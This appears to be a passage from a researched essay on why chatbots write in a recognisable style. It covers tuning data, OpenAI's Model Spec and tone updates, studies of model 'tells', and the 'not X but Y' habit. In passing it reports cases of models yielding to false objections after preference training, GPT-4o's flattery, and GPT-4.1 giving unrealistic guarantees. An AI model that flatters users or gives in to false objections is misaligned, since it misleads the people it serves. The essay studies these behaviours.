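The approach also works for literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had chatbots and professionally trained writers imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples, an AI detector flagged 97% of their passages, and readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human ones. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The detector flagged 3% of the new passages, and the trained readers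 preferred ChatGPT's writing about 58% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the loss of habits such as clichés.

Both tasks are narrow, and a model retrained to write tweets may be worse at answering questions. But the results show that language models don't have to write in the usual chatbot style. Developers can also change the style between versions of a general chatbot. In the study by Clark and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

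### Where data and tuning overlap

Tuning is itself done with data, although explanations of chatbot style often treat training data and tuning as alternatives. Dawkins and colleagues removed much of the style by training models on chosen examples, which is also how instruction tuning works. The same method could have strengthened the style if the examples had been a chatbot's polished answers. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lines went through the same kinds of tuning but lost variety at different stages, apparently because their data differed.

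The result also depends on how the training data are used. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate only the preferred answers in its preference data, it became more likely to give in to false objections, but the increase was less than half as large as with DPO, which also used the rejected answers. When they swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, training on the same text reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it.

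Training can also use the same text in several ways. A chatbot's answer about sourdough might appear on a website and enter the next base model's training text. A developer might also use it as an example for instruction tuning, or as the preferred answer in a preference pair. To explain where a trait came from, researchers need to identify both the text and how training used it. For example, they can test whether a model learned to hedge from the preferred answers during DPO by swapping the labels or rewriting the answers, but the claim that it learned to hedge from tuning is too vague to test this way.

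## Tone that developers choose and revise

Raters, training text and length limits can give a chatbot habits that nobody planned, but developers choose part of its tone. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave on matters from risky requests to formatting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". If developers include warmth in such a document, a chatbot may be warm because they wanted it to be, even if raters are indifferent.

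### What OpenAI asks for

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published in May, divided its principles into objectives, rules and defaults. The February 2025 version has a section headed "Be approachable". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the default conversational style is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Warmth and empathy cover much of what researchers count as positive politeness and as responding to the reader's feelings.

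Those words still allow very different replies. The chatbot's "What a wonderful project to take on!" and the friend's "Ugh, that's so annoying" are both warm responses to a flat loaf. The kind of warmth a model learns depends on its training examples and rewards.

Users can change some defaults. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company prefers to make as many instructions as possible "guidelines", which users can override implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. By 27 October, the *Model Spec* also included a promise that customization in products such as ChatGPT would never override anything stricter than a guideline.

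The October revision also set limits on empathy, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). When people are in distress, models should acknowledge their feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". Models should also avoid language that could make someone emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Both limits are meant to separate warmth from the kind of flattery GPT-4o had produced six months earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on handling questions that rest on a false premise.

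The release notes also announce changes to ChatGPT's tone, including these from 2026:

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
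| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, more natural in conversation, with fewer long or bulleted answers |

The first two changes came 19 days apart and seem to conflict. Users can also pick a base style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emojis.

A tone the developer chooses can still reflect what people like. OpenAI says its 3 March update came directly from user feedback. Unlike in preference tuning, staff had to interpret that feedback and decide what to change.

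Most of these changes concern politeness, emotion or layout. OpenAI doesn't ask for dense nouns in any of them, and making answers easier to read would probably mean using fewer. Heavy nominalization therefore looks more like a by-product of training than a policy, although OpenAI may ask for things that it leaves out of its public notes.

### How a written policy reaches the model

Publishing a policy doesn't change a model. The developer has to work it into the training or the prompt.

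Developers can set a chatbot's tone through example answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Boggia describes it in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a set of written principles and rewrites it. If one principle requires courtesy, the model might add a greeting to a curt draft. The developer can then use the rewritten answers for instruction tuning.

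Developers can also use an AI rater, giving a model the policy and two answers and asking which answer follows the policy better. Those choices can train a reward model, just as people's choices do. The resulting reward may be higher for features the policy never mentioned, as the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality was for mentions of goblins.

The quickest way to change a chatbot's tone is to put instructions in the system prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. OpenAI labelled the change of 22 January a system prompt update. The update of 10 February also applied to the API, the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models with their own prompts, so OpenAI probably changed the model itself that time, though this isn't stated in the release notes. For an update in October 2025, according to the notes, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and respond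 in supportive language.

OpenAI already uses a model to test answers against the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, gave several models 596 prompts covering 225 points in it. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer from 1 to 7, using the text of the Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. It graded every answer five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

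GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. These totals include honesty and safety as well as tone, so they don't measure how well each model followed the instruction to be warm. The Spec had also changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Even so, the test shows that a developer can turn a written description of tone into the kind of score that reinforcement learning requires.

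Models do not always follow such texts. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' published policies, using each developer's models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 was supposed to be "rationally optimistic" but gave unrealistic guarantees.

### Friendlier but less professional

Changing one part of a chatbot's tone can also change others. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 125 papers on conversational systems and picked out 13 adjectives that researchers often put in prompts, such as "friendly", "polite" and "professional". They had eight models answer opening messages with and without an instruction to show one of these qualities, and asked for answers of about the same length. They then used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge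 which answer showed more of each quality.

In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly answer made six of the eight models sound less professional. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge rated the friendly answer more professional in 37.6% of 500 comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. In conversations about tasks, asking some models to be professional made them less friendly. Across all pairs of different qualities, asking for one quality moved the result for the other an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%.

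Cho and colleagues tried to correct such side effects with extra prompting, instruction tuning, DPO and direct changes to the models' internal activity. These methods often restored some of the lost quality but commonly weakened the one the prompt had asked for. The researchers attribute this trade-off to wording choices that affect both qualities. Opening with "Hey, lovely to hear from you!", for example, makes a reply friendlier but less professional.

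The study has no human judges, and an AI judge may treat "friendly" and "professional" as opposites more readily than people would. The main experiment changed only the prompt, so training a model to be friendlier might have different side effects. But if the pattern holds, a developer who releases a version that is both warmer and less formal may have made only one decision.

### New versions and new habits

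*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published in September 2026, covers several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Graphite has released the data for others to check. The study compares 10,000 web articles that people wrote before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics by each of nine models. A "tell" is a word, phrase or pattern that a model uses much more often than people do.

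| Compared with human articles | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 88% fewer | About the same | Far fewer |
| Score for mannered prose | 1.2 times | About 2.5 times | About 2.5 times |
| Typical wording | "rather than", "not simply" | "single most" | "furthermore" |
| A conspicuous excess | Corrective phrasing, 12 times | "Less X, more Y" comparisons, 82 times | Intensifiers such as "absolutely", 13 times |

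As with "tapestry", the largest multiples are for patterns that people seldom use.

About 65% of the tells belong to only one company's models. Tells also change quickly between models from the same company. GPT-6 Astra has around 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models share only 45% of their combined tells. "In addition" is 14 times as common in Sol's articles as in Astra's, and "need not" is 17 times as common in Astra's.

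The average strength of 11 well-known tells of chatbot writing fell at all three companies, by between 21% and 50%. Astra uses such tells 29% less often than people do, but its overall choice of words is further from human writing than GPT-4.1's was. In contrast, Claude Opus 5's choice of words is closer to human writing than Opus 4's was.

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026) reports a similar experiment. The newspaper gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its own articles and had them write full versions without consulting the web. It then compared 55,940 sentences by people and models, and checked the results against writing from three American news organisations and a set of hit novels.

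The models no longer wrote "delve", but they overused "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences". The models, especially Gemini and Claude, also used more nominalizations and words with Latin-derived endings than people did. Their sentences were longer and had fewer commas, semicolons and parentheses. The punctuation differed partly because the models didn't quote experts, which they could hardly do from a summary without making up quotes.

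Both studies found that ChatGPT now uses far fewer em dashes than people. Claude used more than human writers in The Economist's test and about as many in Druck's, but the studies used different human texts and may have used different model versions. The Economist also concludes that AI prose becomes more human with every update, whereas Druck found this for Claude but not for ChatGPT. Noun-heavy prose seems to have lasted longer than "delve" and the em dash, since Reinhart and colleagues found it in GPT-4o two years earlier.

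### "Not X but Y"

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that the corrective phrasing Astra overuses is a broad category that includes "rather than", "not just" and "does not", and that such constructions often have a legitimate use. For example, "The clinic is on Mill Road, not Mill Lane" could keep a patient from going to the wrong street. The more notorious version denies something nobody had suggested, as in "This isn't a sandwich. It's a statement."

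*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful corrections from unnecessary or wrong ones in Mandarin. Five commercial models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as human writers. Of 307 examples from the models, 1.3% were wrong and 52.8% were unnecessary because the context gave no reason to reject X or had already ruled it out. Of 33 human examples, 33.3% were unnecessary. The human sample is small, and a Claude model labeled the models' examples before the researchers audited the labels.

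Peng and colleagues also looked for the origin of the habit. They gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether a sentence said "not X, but Y" or "Y, not X". Three of the five scored the first order higher in 68–77% of comparisons, excluding ties, even when the correction was unnecessary. One of the others favoured the reverse order. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 generally favoured keeping an unnecessary correction over stating Y alone. It called one such sentence, about the footballer Lionel Messi, "slightly odd logically" but chose it because the sentence "reads smoothly and passionately".

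The construction became more common with instruction tuning in all five families of open models tested, and rose again with DPO in the two families that had a DPO version. In the preference data for those two, preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely than rejected ones to contain it. This fits the idea that tuning makes the construction more common. But ten of the twelve open versions still used it at most about half as often as people. The study can't explain most of the commercial models' excess use of the construction, because those models are newer and may be much larger, and their developers don't publish the training data.

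#### How easily the habit goes away

Boggia counted a similar group of English phrases in text from three sizes of Claude. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, while people used them 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times and people used them 8.2 times. The other five genres with human samples showed no significant difference, and neither of these two differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were also old, and included some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

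The counting program may also have distorted the comparison. In a check on Italian texts, 82% of the phrases it flagged in models' writing were real examples, compared with only 17% in human writing. If the English program makes errors at the same rates, the corrected figures for speeches would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for humans, and those for answers to questions would be about 1.1 and 1.4. The models' excess in speeches would then be much larger, and their shortage in answers would almost disappear.

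Boggia then tried several ways to reduce the habit in Italian, where human writers use these phrases about 12 times per 10,000 words in essays and 14 times in speeches:

| Method | Uses per 10,000 words, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Keeping the best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 |
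| Having a model rewrite the answer | 59.9 | 0 |
| DPO on 570 pairs of answers | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Instruction tuning on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

Claude's instruction was to write affirmatively and avoid this kind of phrasing. It worked well for speeches and essays, but the smaller reduction in promotional texts could be due to chance (p = 0.43). The two larger Claude models stopped using the phrases, and the smallest used them about half as often.

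Boggia attributes the habit mainly to preference tuning and to promotional text in the training data, but acknowledges that the essay's measurements can't settle the cause. DPO's failure here is weak evidence against preference tuning. In the tests that covered all three genres, the starting rates ranged from about 60 to 75, so the apparent rise after DPO may be noise. Soligo and colleagues used DPO with only 280 preference pairs to remove nearly all of Gemma's highly frustrated answers.

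Boggia's instruction tuning of the small Qwen2.5 7B model reduced its use of the phrases to below the human rate. The training produced a LoRA adapter, a small, separate set of adjustments to the model whose strength Boggia could vary. At 75% strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. At 25%, however, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0. Boggia did not systematically check whether the content of the answers stayed the same.

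### What a quick change can prove

Such rapid changes are hard to reconcile with the neutrality hypothesis. Ordinary English did not change much between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, yet more than half of the tells found in the two models appeared in only one of them. Plain language should also look much the same from one company to the next, but most tells appear in only a single company's models.

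Developers appear to have deliberately suppressed ChatGPT's em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* found that GPT-4.1 used about three times as many as the human essays in its comparison, and Astra now uses 88% fewer than people do. A model moving towards average prose would have stopped near the human rate. GPT-4o similarly went from using too many hashtags to too few after training on human tweets.

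The decline of other well-known signs of chatbot writing is less conclusive. They became well known because older models overused them, so they would tend to be less common in newer models even if habits came and went at random.

The case for tuning as the cause has a larger gap. A new version may have a new base model, newer training text and different example answers as well as new preference data, and companies seldom publish enough to separate their effects. Any of these could explain Astra's frequent use of "need not" or the flatter emotion in GPT-5 Mini's writing. A system prompt could also produce large differences, since a single line cut Claude's corrective phrases by about 70% in two genres.

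A change in style that came from a new base model would still count against the neutrality hypothesis. If a style comes from averaging millions of writers, two base models trained on similar collections of text should have roughly the same style. If they don't, something particular about the text or the training must have caused the difference.

Updates that keep the same version name offer a better test of tuning. GPT-5.2 Instant became "more measured and grounded" within three weeks of becoming more conversational. That is little time to train a new base model, so the change almost certainly came from later training or from the prompt. Researchers with API access to both versions could give them the same requests and system prompt, then count compliments, hedges and nominalizations. Any difference would very probably come from tuning. OpenAI's announcement gives no such counts, so it is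 evidence of the tone the company wanted, not of how much the answers changed.
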